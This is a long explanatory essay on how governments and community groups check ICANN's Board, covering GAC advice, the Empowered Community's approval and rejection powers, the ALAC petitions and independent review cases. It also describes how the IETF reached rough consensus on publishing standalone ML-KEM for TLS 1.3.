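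After a wider discussion, the Board and the GAC agreed to keep the auctions but let applicants submit a replacement name, which would reduce the number of contests. On 26 January 2025 the Board rejected the GAC's original advice and adopted this solution. The governments won a change in the rules, though not the one they first asked for. Applicants without much money may benefit, but nobody can know until the names go through the process.

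Governments did not dictate the final result in any of these three disputes. But disputes leave a public record only when the Board is willing to resist. BTW Media points out that a Board that never proposes anything contrary to GAC advice may have been persuaded by the advice or deterred by the consequences of rejecting it, and counting rejections cannot show which. It proposes that reviewers sample both the advice the Board accepted and the advice it refused, which would be a better test. Until someone does that, the evidence supports the claim that governments can delay decisions and win concessions, but not that they control the outcome.

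### What governments asked for in 2025 and 2026

Governments have kept the basic arrangement. When the GAC revised its principles in June 2025, it changed only two, which deal with its officers and elections, and left the consensus rule as it was. Since then, its requests have mostly been about speed and joining the work earlier.

Registration data, the records of who holds each domain name, is one example. The Board had declined to adopt a package of 18 recommendations for a system to handle requests for non-public data. In the Mumbai communiqué of March 2026, the GAC supported that decision because it allowed the Council to revise them. The GAC also asked the Board and the Council to move quickly and set clear timelines, and welcomed a plan to let advisory committees join the Council's drafting team. ICANN answered the communiqué point by point. In May the GAC's chair, Nicolas Caballero,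 asked for three-way talks with the Council and the Board on the accuracy of the data and on longer-term policy priorities (Caballero, 2026, *Convening a Trilateral Dialogue to Address Domain Registration Data Accuracy during ICANN86*).

The GAC met in Seville in June. Board chair Tripti Sinha's reply to the meeting's communiqué, *ICANN86 Seville GAC Communiqué* (2026), listed eight "issues of importance", among them abuse of the domain name system and support for new applicants, but no consensus advice, so none of the eight could trigger the 60 percent vote. Governments may have been satisfied with discussion or unable to agree on anything stronger. The GNSO Council also reviewed the communiqué and sent the Board comments on 10 July, so the firms and nonprofits that write the policies can respond to what governments say about them. Governments that want authority over internet policy, not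 only a hearing, have sought it mainly at the United Nations.

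## How ICANN's groups can check its Board

Until 30 September 2016, the United States had much more power over ICANN than other governments did. It held the contract under which ICANN ran the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), the office that keeps the master lists of top-level domains, address blocks and protocol numbers. It could have moved that contract to another operator, so a Board that behaved badly enough risked losing the work that made ICANN important. When the contract lapsed, the groups inside ICANN took over part of the United States' role as a check on the Board. They act through an association called the Empowered Community, which can reject or approve certain Board decisions. A single company or person with a grievance can separately seek arbitration before an outside panel.

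### What replaced the American contract

The US government announced in March 2014 that it would give up its role, and losing the contract exposed a gap in ICANN's legal form. ICANN had no shareholders or members who could vote out its directors, and the groups that nominated directors could not remove them. The working group that later ran the stress tests on government advice also set out to give the community powers it could enforce in court. One draft would have made the community ICANN's sole legal member, a status with broad rights under California law. The Board objected, and the group settled for a "sole designator", a party with the right to choose and remove a nonprofit's directors. The Board adopted this arrangement in ICANN's *Bylaws* (2016) on 27 May, and it took effect when the contract ended.

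The Empowered Community has five members, called Decisional Participants. Three are the GNSO, the GAC and the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents individual internet users. The other two are the country-code body (ccNSO) and the Address Supporting Organization (ASO), which represents the five regional registries that hand out internet addresses. All five count equally, so the GAC, a committee of national governments, has the same weight as the ASO. ICANN's two technical advisory committees have no vote. Each member sends a delegate to a small administration, and the delegate must follow that member's instructions.

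The association has no staff or property, but it is a legal person, and ICANN has agreed in its bylaws not to dispute that in court. It formally appoints every director except the chief executive, but it must appoint whomever the nominating bodies put forward.

ICANN's groups can remove directors. A body that nominated a director can dismiss that director by a three-quarters vote. Removing one of the eight directors chosen by the Nominating Committee requires the support of three Decisional Participants, with no more than one opposed. Four Decisional Participants can dismiss all fifteen appointed directors at once. Before joining the Board, each of the fifteen signs a resignation letter that takes effect on removal, so a dismissed director has little room to contest the decision.

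The old threat of moving the contract still exists in a weaker form. An ICANN affiliate now does the naming part of IANA's work. The bylaws provide for periodic reviews of its performance and for a process that could take the work away from it. If the Board rejects such a review's recommendations, the Empowered Community can make the Board reconsider.

### Consent and objection

Some Board decisions take effect only if the Empowered Community approves them. These are changes to the articles of incorporation, the sale of all or most of ICANN's assets, and changes to "fundamental" bylaws, which include the rules on independent review and on oversight of the root zone's operation. ICANN's budgets, its operating and strategic plans, and changes to all other bylaws stand unless the Empowered Community rejects them.

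| Decision | Bodies that must support it | Most that may object |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw or the articles, or an asset sale | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Reject a change to a standard bylaw | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Reject a budget or plan, or a decision about the office that runs the naming work | 4 of 5 | 1 |
| Remove a director whom the Nominating Committee chose | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Recall every director except the chief executive | 4 of 5 | 1 |

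The limit on objections matters where only three bodies must agree. It has no effect where four must agree, because only one is left to object. If the GNSO, the ccNSO and ALAC want to reject a bylaw change and the other two object, the change stands. Two objections also defeat a proposal that needs the bodies' approval, which stops the Board, whereas objections to a rejection protect the Board's decision.

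The two procedures differ most in what happens when a body does nothing. A Decisional Participant that misses the deadline has abstained, which counts as neither support nor objection. When the Board needs the community's approval, a change fails if three bodies abstain, even if nobody opposes it. When the community has to reject a change to stop it, the change takes effect if three bodies abstain, even if the other two oppose it. A budget takes effect if only two abstain, even if the other three oppose it.

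The default therefore determines what happens when the groups don't act. If a change needs their approval, the Board can't alter the existing rules while nobody is watching, but a sensible repair can fail because volunteers were busy. If a change takes effect unless the groups reject it, the organization can keep working, but whoever thinks something has gone wrong has to make the effort to stop it. ICANN requires approval for changes to the few rules that limit the Board's own power and allows rejection for ordinary business, where a missed deadline could otherwise leave it without a budget. Anyone writing group consent into rules for AI systems would also have to pick a default, and if the groups rarely pay attention, that choice could matter more than the threshold.

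If a bylaw change comes solely from a policy that the GNSO or another policy-making body developed, the Empowered Community can reject the change only if that body supports the rejection.

If the Board ignores a decision of the Empowered Community, any participant that supported the decision can ask for mediation and then propose arbitration. ICANN pays both sides' costs, including the community's lawyers. If the Board loses, it has 30 days to comply. The community can also go to court.

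### The rejection clock

The rejection process begins when ICANN's secretary notifies the Decisional Participants of a Board decision. Any individual then has 21 days to petition one of the five participants to oppose the decision, under that participant's rules. The petition goes further only if the participant accepts it within the same 21 days. A petition against a budget or plan must be based on a significant issue that somebody raised during the public comment period.

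The petitioning body then has seven days to find one other Decisional Participant that supports it. Without a second supporter the process ends automatically.

Once a petition has the support it needs, ICANN holds a community forum within the next 21 days. Directors and staff are expected to attend and answer questions, but the forum makes no decisions. The petitioners can withdraw the petition if the discussion satisfies them. Except in a budget dispute, they can also ask to hold the forum at ICANN's next public meeting, which lengthens the process. After the forum, each body has 21 days to support the rejection, object or abstain. The whole process takes 70 days if nobody extends it. Approval needs no petition and takes about 51 days, with 30 for the forum and 21 for the decision.

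Seven days is short for bodies that must consult large memberships. The GNSO Council, which takes these decisions by House, normally meets once a month. A petitioner can give the other bodies more time by acting early, because the seven days start only when the 21-day window closes. A petition made on the first day gives them four weeks to consider it, compared with one week for a petition made on the last day.

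When the community challenges a Board decision that carried out the GAC's consensus advice, the GAC may still give its views, but they count as neither support nor objection. Otherwise, governments could persuade the Board to act and then help defeat the challenge. Challenges that normally need support from four of the five bodies then need three of the remaining four. Those that normally need three, such as a challenge to a bylaw change, still need three and so become harder to win.

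The exclusion applies only if the Board stated in its resolution that the advice was a material factor. For a recall of the whole Board, it applies only after an arbitration panel finds that the Board broke its own rules in following the advice.

### The two ALAC petitions

ALAC has tried to use these powers twice, both times over the delay of ICANN's Specific Reviews. In each review, a team of up to 21 people chosen by the chairs of ICANN's groups examines part of ICANN's performance and makes recommendations to the Board. One of these, the Accountability and Transparency Review, covers the Board's own conduct, among other things, and under the bylaws should take place about every five years. On 19 May 2025 the Board again deferred the fourth such review while the community discussed how to reform the whole review system, a process called the Review of Reviews.

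The opponents of the delay had a stake in it. A draft *Reconsideration Request* (2025) asked the Board to reverse itself. It came from several ALAC members and the ATRT3 Implementation Shepherds, who follow up the recommendations of the third accountability review. A message on an ICANN mailing list proposed that ALAC turn its earlier letter to the Board into formal advice, file its own request for reconsideration, and then seek a request from the community as a whole, called the Empowered Community. In a reconsideration, the Board re-examines its own action after one of its committees makes a recommendation. Anyone the action has harmed can ask for this, but a request from the Empowered Community needs other groups to join.

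ALAC delivered its petition on 19 June 2025. Other bodies had 21 days to support it, according to *Community Reconsideration Petition from ALAC to the Empowered Community Administration* (2025), a notice to users of the regional address registries from their coordinating body, the NRO. No other body had supported the petition when the period ended on 10 July.

The GNSO came closest to a debate. Its intellectual property constituency told the Council it backed the petition, according to an email in ICANN's *Petition for an EC Request Reconsideration on on the postponement of ATRT4*. Others on the Council proposed a motion not to support it. The trade publication Domain Incite's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* reported that the Council put off the vote until August, when it no longer mattered, and that neither the ASO nor the GAC seemed to have taken a public position.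 It also reported the opposing argument that the community should finish reforming the reviews before ICANN started another. By its account, no group had previously tried to use the Empowered Community's powers in the nearly nine years since the community acquired them.

ALAC later complained that the other participants had dismissed the petition "without explanation". That description fits the bodies that said nothing better than it fits the GNSO, where members argued about the matter and ran out of time. The rules don't require anyone to give an explanation, and silence was enough to end the process.

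The second attempt concerned the same delay. In February 2026 ICANN proposed to write the pause into the bylaws instead of renewing it by resolution. At-Large's *Standard Bylaws Amendment* (2026), the working page for ALAC's comments, reproduces the terms. The duty to hold Specific Reviews would stop for 12 months, which could be extended to a maximum of 24 if the reform talks were progressing. If the talks produced nothing, the old reviews would restart on a staggered schedule, because overlapping reviews had been part of the problem. ICANN said many people in the community had asked it for a clearer basis for the delay. The Board approved the amendment on 3 May, and Jeffrey (2026), ICANN's general counsel, notified the Decisional Participants on 11 May. Since this was a standard bylaw, it would take effect unless they rejected it.

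ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) gave several grounds:

- *The gap between reviews.* The last accountability review reported in May 2020. A pause of 24 months, a further 90 days to begin and a year of work would put the next recommendations at September 2029 at the earliest, more than nine years later. The next security review and the next review of registration data would come later still.
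- *Changing a rule after missing it.* ICANN had already delayed three reviews beyond the bylaws' timetable, and the amendment would make the delay lawful instead of ending it.
- *Unfinished work.* ICANN had still not properly carried out recommendations that the Board had accepted from earlier reviews, including one on competition and consumer trust that finished in 2018.
- *The Board's response to comments.* Few if any of ALAC's suggestions appeared in the final text.
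- *Priorities.* ICANN was concentrating on the coming round of new domain endings, which should bring in a lot of money.

The first ground is the strongest, though the September 2029 date assumes the longest possible pause. A 12-month pause would give 2028. ALAC had also accepted part of the plan in its April comment, agreeing that an accountability review could begin within 90 days of the duty resuming, provided this set no precedent. The disagreement was mostly over how long the pause could last.

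On the fourth ground, both sides were describing their own conduct. ICANN's *Summary Report* (2026) on the comments promised changes, including regular reports during the pause and firmer safeguards against overlapping reviews. These were not the changes ALAC wanted, which were an early restart and a binding timetable for old recommendations. ALAC conceded that it had sent its views as a public comment, not formal advice, and that the Board did not have to adopt them. The petition infers its charge about money from ICANN's activity and offers no evidence that revenue influenced the Board's vote.

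ALAC petitioned on 1 June, the last permitted day, so the other four bodies had until the end of 8 June to support the petition. The ASO asked users of all five regional registries for their views on the registries' mailing lists. ASO's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026) records that nobody wrote in support, so the ASO declined. Its users had about a week to respond on a subject far from their daily work, so their silence is better evidence of a lack of interest than of approval of the pause. The country-code body, the GNSO and the GAC sent no notice of support either. The Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) ended the process on 9 June. Jonathan Zuck, who had signed the petition as ALAC's chair, was one of the five people named at the end of the notice, because as ALAC's delegate he had to certify that the petition had failed.

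If the pause had been a fundamental bylaw, the same silence could have defeated it, because the Board would have needed three supporters and, with four bodies silent, would have had none. The comparison is imperfect, because bodies that knew their silence would block the change might have spoken up for it, and ICANN did have some support for a pause. Still, the outcome is better evidence of what discourages groups from acting than of what they thought of the amendment. A body that joins another's petition uses scarce meeting time, and perhaps goodwill with the Board, on a complaint that is not its own.

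Two failed petitions cannot settle whether the powers work, because the Board might behave better knowing they exist, and its voting record would not show that. But the powers have not stopped the one Board action that a Decisional Participant formally tried to use them to stop. The obstacle was finding a second supporter within seven days, a step that comes long before the thresholds of three and four apply.

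### What the community approved in the same months

While ALAC was looking for a supporter, the Empowered Community was considering changes to Articles 17 and 18, which are fundamental bylaws that can't be changed without its consent. CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* describes the main changes. Article 17 concerns the Customer Standing Committee, which monitors how well ICANN's affiliate runs the naming work. The amendments let the committee have alternate members, move some operating details from the bylaws into its charter, and lengthen the interval between reviews of its effectiveness from three years to five. Article 18 governs the wider reviews of the naming work. The ASO supported the changes, and the Empowered Community approved them in July.

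Within a few weeks, the same five bodies let one relaxation of ICANN's review duties take effect by inaction and approved another. The approved changes were narrower and had no organized opponent. They show that the approval procedure can produce a result when the groups are broadly content. The community must also consent to changes in its own remedies. NRO's *Notice of Board Approval of Fundamental Bylaws Amendments* (2024) recorded the start of the same procedure for changes to the sections on reconsideration and independent review, in connection with ICANN's grant program.

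### Independent review, for one losing party

A company that loses a decision at ICANN rarely has the support of three or four groups, so its main remedy is the Independent Review Process, the arbitration that ICM Registry used over .xxx and Amazon used over .amazon. Any person or organization directly harmed by a breach of ICANN's articles of incorporation or bylaws may bring a claim. Applicants for new domain endings must give up their right to sue ICANN in court, which makes the arbitration more important.

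The claimant and ICANN each choose one arbitrator, and those two choose the third. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution, part of the American Arbitration Association, administers the cases under its *Interim Supplementary Procedures*. The panel examines the dispute afresh and decides by majority, but it must not replace the Board's reasonable business judgment with its own. ICANN pays for the panel, and each side normally pays its own lawyers. A panel should finish within six months.

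The bylaws describe the result as final and binding, and a winner can ask a court to enforce it. But they give a panel few powers. It can declare that ICANN broke its rules, recommend that ICANN suspend a decision, and allocate some costs. The bylaws list no power to award a domain name, which is the basis of the complaint that a winner gets only a ruling. Two disputes test that complaint. In both, the parties published accounts that favored themselves, so the panels' decisions are a better guide to what happened.

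DotConnectAfrica Trust, a nonprofit registered in Mauritius, applied to run .africa, as did a South African registry supported by the African Union Commission. In April 2013 the GAC issued consensus advice against DotConnectAfrica's application, and a Board committee accepted that advice in June. DotConnectAfrica asked for independent review. While the case was pending, ICANN signed a contract with the South African registry, and the review panel ordered ICANN not to proceed.

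ICANN argued that any ruling would be advisory, but in ICDR's *Declaration on the IRP Procedure* the panel held that its decisions would bind both sides. On 9 July 2015 the panel found that the Board had broken its own rules by accepting the governments' objection without investigating it. It recommended that ICANN keep .africa on hold and let DotConnectAfrica's application continue through the remaining stages.

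One of those stages required support from at least 60 percent of Africa's national governments, and the evaluators found that DotConnectAfrica did not have it. ICANN gave .africa to the rival in February 2017. DotConnectAfrica had meanwhile sued in California despite the waiver. The courts there eventually ruled that it could not sue, because it had persuaded the panel to issue a binding ruling by arguing that it had no access to a court.

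The second dispute began in July 2016, when a small company called Nu Dotco won .web at auction for $135 million. Verisign, which runs .com, supplied the money in return for Nu Dotco's promise to transfer .web to it later. The runner-up, Afilias, argued that this secret arrangement broke the auction's rules and that .web should go to Afilias instead. ICANN did not rule on the complaint, but in 2018 it moved toward a contract with Nu Dotco, and Afilias requested an independent review that November.

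The panel ruled in May 2021, after two and a half years, that ICANN had violated its commitment to apply its policies objectively and fairly by leaving the complaint undecided while moving ahead with .web. But it refused to disqualify Nu Dotco or award .web to Afilias, holding that ICANN first had to decide whether anyone had broken the rules. In April 2023 the Board decided that Nu Dotco had not broken them. Altanovo, the successor to Afilias in the dispute, began a second independent review that July.

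Both cases fit the complaint, since each claimant won its review but did not receive the name. ICM Registry and Amazon also won their reviews, and the Board later let both names go ahead. Competition for the names may explain the difference, though these are four of the best-known disputes and not a representative sample. ICM and Amazon had no rival applicant for the same ending, so no one else was in line for the name once the Board dropped its objection. In .africa and .web, there was a rival applicant, whose claim the panel had not been asked to judge in full.

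The best argument for the limited remedy is that the arbitration is between the claimant and ICANN, so a panel that awarded the name would be taking it from a third company that had not chosen any of the arbitrators. DotConnectAfrica's failure at the next stage also shows that an applicant who is refused unfairly can be one who would have failed a fair test. The panel gave DotConnectAfrica back its chance, which was arguably all it had lost.

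The argument is a much weaker excuse for the delay. A claimant who proves that the Board mishandled a decision has already paid for years of legal work, and then the same Board makes the decision again. A deadline for the new decision would leave the choice with ICANN and would not harm third parties. The bylaws already require the Board to respond to a ruling at its next meeting where feasible, but the Board can respond without making the new decision. In the .web case, the Board took almost two years to decide the question that the panel had faulted it for avoiding.

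## How the IETF decides by rough consensus

Each ICANN procedure gives listed groups votes, an advisory role or a right to petition. In the IETF, people take part as individuals, and no company, government or user organisation holds a seat. Bucknall and colleagues point out that there are also no national delegations. A government that wants something from a standard has to send somebody to argue for it, and that person has the same formal standing as any other participant.

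The computer scientist David Clark gave the IETF its motto in 1992: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code". A practical reason for rejecting votes is that the IETF has no members, so nobody can say how many votes would make a majority.

### From draft to published standard

An IETF document normally goes through these steps:

1. Somebody writes a draft and posts it publicly. It expires after six months unless the author updates it.
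2. The chairs of a working group ask the group's mailing list whether to take the draft on. This is the adoption call. After adoption the group controls the text, and the author becomes its editor.
3. When the text looks finished, the chairs issue a working group last call, which asks whether it is ready to publish.
4. The chairs read the replies and decide whether the group has reached rough consensus. If it has, they ask the steering group to publish the document.
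5. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of the IETF's chair and the directors of its subject areas, issues a last call to the whole IETF, normally for at least two weeks.
6. The directors review the document. Any of them can hold it up by entering a "Discuss", which must describe a problem that the authors or the group can resolve.
7. The RFC Editor prepares the approved text and publishes it.

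Anyone who disagrees with a working group's decision can appeal within two months of it. Under RFC 2026, the IETF's basic procedural document, the person goes first to the chairs, then to the area directors, who "shall attempt to resolve the dispute", and then to the steering group. The final appeal in most disputes is to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee that oversees the internet's technical design.

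### What counts as rough consensus

Two documents explain the test, with different emphases. RFC 2418, which sets the rules for working groups, states that the dominant view should normally prevail. As a rough guide, it says that 51 percent of a group is not enough and 99 percent is more than enough, and it leaves anything in between to the chair. It also warns chairs not to mistake volume or persistence for agreement.

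Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014) focuses on objections, which a group must address but need not accommodate by changing the document. To address an objection, the group must understand it, weigh it and have a reason for going ahead anyway. RFC 7282 describes good practice and does not bind chairs, but people on both sides of IETF disputes cite it.

Under this test, a hundred people in favour and five against may not be rough consensus. Suppose the five show that a protocol will overload busy networks, and the hundred reply only that they like it and have already built it. The group can't go ahead because nobody has answered the objection. Conversely, if five people have worked on a design for a year and dealt with a known drawback, and a hundred newcomers then raise that drawback without adding anything, the chairs may find rough consensus for the five.

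Resnick advises chairs to ask who cannot live with a proposal, and why, before asking who prefers it, because an engineer may prefer another design and still have no reason to block this one.

At a meeting, the chair may ask everyone who favours an option to hum, and then everyone who opposes it. The hums show roughly what people in the room think and how strongly they feel, without producing a vote count that the winning side can cite. RFC 7282 treats a hum as a way to begin a discussion, so a chair who hears a loud hum against a proposal should ask for reasons. A hum cannot settle the matter, because working groups confirm decisions on their mailing lists, where people who missed the meeting can object.

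### Who chooses the judges

This process depends on the chairs, whom the area directors appoint and can replace. A nominating committee, whose rules are in RFC 8713, chooses the area directors and most of the other leaders, usually for two-year terms. Its ten voting members are drawn at random from volunteers who have recently taken part in the IETF, and no more than two may have the same main employer or sponsor. The draw follows a published method and uses public random numbers, such as lottery results, so anyone can check it. The Internet Architecture Board must confirm the committee's choices for the steering group.

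A company with many staff at the IETF can improve its odds of getting seats by having them all volunteer, but it cannot hold more than a fifth of the votes. The draw also makes lobbying harder, because nobody knows in advance who will be on the committee. The draw does not correct for bias in who volunteers, and people whose employers pay for their time can qualify more easily. The committee also has only indirect control over any one ruling, since it can replace a director at the end of a term but cannot reverse a chair's finding. Bucknall and colleagues credit the IETF with formal accountability up to its highest offices but note that people dispute how open it is in practice.

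### ML-KEM with and without a second lock

The hardest recent test of these rules concerns Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Before encrypting anything, a browser and a website must agree on a secret key over a connection that others may be watching. They have long used elliptic-curve cryptography for this, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Nobody has built one, but an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it if someone does.

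ML-KEM is a method designed to resist quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised it in August 2024. The browser creates a pair of keys and sends the public one to the website, which uses it to wrap a random secret. Only the browser's private key can unwrap that secret.

A hybrid key exchange runs an elliptic-curve method and a post-quantum method and combines their secrets, so an eavesdropper must break both. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes for the most widely used version. The elliptic-curve part adds 32 bytes to the 1,184 the browser sends and 32 to the 1,088 it receives, an increase of less than 3 percent each way.

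The TLS working group adopted the hybrid draft in March 2025, and nobody contested the finding of consensus. The dispute was over another draft, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), which lets client and server use ML-KEM alone. Deirdre Connolly, who wrote it, is one of the working group's three chairs. She recused herself, so the other two, Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner, judged the replies.

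Opponents say the elliptic-curve layer adds little overhead and would protect data if ML-KEM failed. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein made their case in several appeals, beginning with Bernstein (2025), *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*. His main example is SIKE, another method designed to resist quantum computers. A 2019 experiment used SIKE on tens of millions of real connections, and in 2022 researchers broke it with ordinary computers. The data stayed protected only because the experiment had kept an elliptic-curve layer. Bernstein also reports that 48 percent of the 69 methods in the first round of NIST's competition have since been broken. That figure overstates the risk to ML-KEM, which won the competition, but he reports that 36 percent of the methods NIST kept for the second round have also been broken. Faulty software could also make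 a sound method insecure. Andrey Jivsov, another opponent, argued that a standalone option would make software more complicated, because programs would have to support the hybrid anyway.

Supporters reply that nobody has found a serious weakness in ML-KEM after years of public review. Some governments and their suppliers want it on its own, and vendors want to sell to them. Supporters expect to drop the older layer eventually because it will protect very little once large quantum computers exist. John Mattsson argued on the mailing list that very small devices are unlikely to run hybrids and might otherwise stay with elliptic curves alone, which would be worse. Supporters also pointed out that the public registry of TLS methods already listed standalone ML-KEM and products already used it, so an IETF document would at least add instructions and warnings.

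The technical disagreement is mostly about how likely ML-KEM, or the software that runs it, is to fail against attacks from ordinary computers, and whether the simplicity of using it alone is worth that risk. A failure would expose every recorded session that relied on it alone at once. The other disagreement, which more analysis of the algorithm cannot resolve, is about what publication means. Opponents such as the cryptographer Tanja Lange expect readers to take any IETF document as a recommendation, whatever its label.

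### The adoption call and the appeals

Salowey and Turner issued the adoption call on 1 April 2025, closed it on 15 April and announced consensus to adopt the draft, but published no count. Bernstein counted 20 people in favour, two in favour on conditions and seven against. Paul Wouters, then one of the two directors for security, later counted 23 in favour, six against and one ambivalent. The lists differ because Wouters counted the two conditional supporters and Connolly herself as in favour, and one reluctant opponent as ambivalent. On either count, about three quarters supported adoption.

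Bernstein also argued that consensus requires the group to consider each comment fairly, try to resolve each objection, and record why it overrode those that remained. He said the chairs had done none of this. RFC 7282 recommends much the same process, apart from the written record.

The appeals process took more than six months to give Bernstein an answer on the substance. The dates below come from his own account, *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus* (Bernstein, 2026).

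- He objected to the chairs on 18 April 2025, and a week later they stood by their finding.
- He complained to the area directors on 5 June. Wouters declined on 12 June to deal with the content.
- He appealed to the steering group in August. On 1 October it told him to file a valid complaint with the area directors, because one paragraph made the existing one invalid.
- He removed the paragraph and filed again on 6 October. Wouters refused the new version the next day because it did not follow a format set out in a steering group statement dated 1 October. Bernstein says he could find no announcement of that statement before he filed.
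- He filed in the new format on 13 October, was refused again, and went back to the steering group. On 1 November it reduced his complaint to one question, whether the chairs had properly found rough consensus, and asked Wouters to answer it.

Wouters answered within hours that they had. He summarised the arguments on both sides and explained why he found the objections insufficient. He argued that no one had shown a basic flaw in ML-KEM, that the IETF still allowed elliptic curves to be used alone, and that the group strongly agreed not to recommend standalone ML-KEM for now.

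That was a reasoned reply on the merits, which Bernstein had been asking for since April. But the steering group had given the review to the director who had already defended the chairs' finding and rejected the complaint three times. Bernstein also objected that Wouters never defined consensus and had quietly replaced "consensus" with "rough consensus". The second objection is weak under working group procedure, since RFC 2418 requires only rough consensus. It has more force against the IETF's description of its results. The published hybrid standard includes the statement that it "represents the consensus of the IETF community", and according to the IETF's record, the standalone draft will carry the same kind of statement.

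The appeals also took up volunteers' time, and some supporters complained that the dispute was draining the working group. On 17 October the chairs restricted Bernstein's posting to the list for 30 days, citing disruptive behaviour, which he called censorship. He filed further complaints, but none reversed the adoption, and the Architecture Board denied the latest on 30 June 2026.

### Three last calls

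After adoption, opponents had to persuade the chairs that the group should not publish a text it had agreed to work on. Nico Williams, who had argued against adoption, accepted in a *WG Last Call* thread that people could no longer hold up publication merely because they disagreed with the result of the adoption call.

The first last call ran from 5 to 26 November 2025. In December the chairs reported that the largest number of participants wanted to publish the draft as it stood, a significant number wanted changes, and a small but vocal number did not want it published at all. They concluded there was no consensus to publish it in that form and sent it back to Connolly, mainly so that she could explain why a user might prefer the hybrid.

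The second call ran from 12 to 27 February 2026. Bernstein counted 22 people against publication and 21 in favour. He is a partisan, but he listed the names and quoted each person, so others could check his work. His 22 opponents included some who might have accepted a revised text, but he estimated that small changes would not resolve the objections of about 20 of them. Participants also disagreed about the purpose of the call. Wouters said the draft had passed the first call, subject to some clarifying text. Kobeissi, a cryptographer who opposed the draft, replied by quoting the chairs' finding that there was no consensus to publish it as it was.

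On 23 March the chairs did not declare whether there was consensus. They asked for work on three matters: key reuse, the text on preferring hybrids, and whether the draft should state its motivation.

The third call opened on 24 June. Salowey (2026), in *WG Last Call*, asked more broadly whether the group should publish any document on standalone ML-KEM. If the answer was no, the group would stop work on the draft. He gave several reasons for asking again. The group had agreed to mark the main hybrid as recommended in the registry, leave standalone ML-KEM without that mark, and ban the reuse of keys across connections. New formal analysis by Kobeissi supported the security of both methods in TLS. Three industry standards bodies, including the one for mobile networks, had written in connection with the draft because they wanted a stable document to refer to.

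Salowey also asked people to say whether they supported publication and to "refrain from further discussion", since the group had heard most of the arguments many times. The request is understandable after fifteen months, but it fits poorly with RFC 7282, because asking people for their positions while discouraging them from giving reasons produces replies that look like ballots. Hundreds of messages followed, and many of them contained arguments anyway.

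| Call | Positions reported | Chairs' finding |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption, April 2025 | 20 for, 2 conditionally for, 7 against (Bernstein); 23 for, 6 against, 1 ambivalent (Wouters) | Consensus to adopt |
| First last call, November 2025 | No figures; the largest number wanted to publish the draft as it was | No consensus to publish it as it was |
| Second last call, February 2026 | 21 for, 22 against (Bernstein) | More work needed |
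| Third last call, June and July 2026 | More for than against; "roughly 7/10" for among selected participants | Rough consensus to publish |

On 19 July Salowey declared rough consensus. The fullest account is *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026) by Marin Ivezic, the founder of a quantum-security consultancy. Salowey wrote that raw counts could not establish rough consensus, and put support at "roughly 7/10" among people who had already taken part in the group or had shown expertise. Within hours Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads work on post-quantum cryptography at the European Commission, asked for the numbers and the method used to weigh them. Salowey replied that the emails were public, that no threshold defined rough consensus, and that the chairs would not release a more detailed analysis.

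The chairs requested publication on 28 July, and the IETF-wide last call ran from 30 July to 13 August. By 12 October the steering group had approved the draft and it was in the RFC Editor's queue. It will be an Informational document, which describes a method without making it a standard. The hybrid became a standards-track document in August 2026, and its main version is marked "Recommended".

The standalone draft labels its own method "N", meaning the IETF has taken no position on whether it is suitable. A group can agree to document a method without agreeing that people should use it. Opponents got the warning they had asked for, though most of them wanted a different outcome. The warning's effect will depend on whether buyers read the registry or just notice that an RFC exists.

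### Claims about the NSA and about stacked votes

Beyond his procedural complaint, Bernstein claims that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, is "trying to buy IETF endorsement of weakened cryptography" through its rules for military purchases. He cites the agency's record, including a leaked budget goal of influencing commercial encryption standards and its part in promoting Dual EC, a random number generator with a back door. He also quotes an NSA employee who wrote that the agency did not expect to support hybrids in national security systems, and a message that supported standalone ML-KEM because important customers were willing to buy it.

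This makes it plausible that American purchasing rules created much of the demand, but it does not show that anyone has weakened ML-KEM or that the NSA directed the group's decision. Bernstein knows of no official statement that the agency will refuse to buy hybrids. In a later version of his complaint, he quotes a May 2025 NSA document that allows hybrids where protocol standards, product availability or compatibility call for them. According to Ivezic, no objector claims that ML-KEM is broken today.

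People with NSA email addresses replied to the third last call. The IETF's rules allow this and give their views no extra weight. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, saw their participation as a reason to recruit opponents and urged readers of a cryptography mailing list to respond before the deadline. Another writer in the thread complained that such campaigns had "substantially undermined" the call by soliciting replies from people who had never taken part.

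Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist who thinks that using ML-KEM alone is a bad idea, claimed in the same thread that both sides had tried to stack the vote, and that the IETF does vote but calls it something else (Gutmann, 2026). He did not say how many participants had been recruited, and the number cannot be reliably determined from the public record, because a newcomer who posts one line of support or opposition may have been recruited or may simply care about the subject.

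One exchange shows how the procedure is supposed to work when distrust is high. In the same thread, Williams, as quoted by Dukhovni (2026), wrote that distrust of the NSA was not a technical argument, and he expected the call to pass. He added that a new message from Jacob Appelbaum, an opponent of the draft, was the kind of technical objection that could defeat it on its own. In ML-KEM the website chooses a random value, and the browser recovers it exactly. If the website's random number generator is faulty, that value may help the other side predict the generator's later output, as an attacker could with Dual EC. Viktor Dukhovni, a supporter of publication, dismissed the objection as scaremongering. The chairs nevertheless had the draft amended to describe the danger and point to safeguards, and the hybrid standard has a similar warning. The group had addressed Appelbaum's objection without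 accommodating his wish to stop the draft.

### What the chairs' judgment rests on

The dispute supports the claim that rough consensus resists head counts. In December 2025 the chairs refused to publish a text that more people supported than any alternative. Objections also helped produce the ban on key reuse, the recommended mark for the hybrid and the warning about random numbers. A simple majority vote in April 2025 would have given the opponents none of these changes. Muhammad Usama Sardar, who had opposed earlier versions, wrote that the eighth revision resolved his technical objections.

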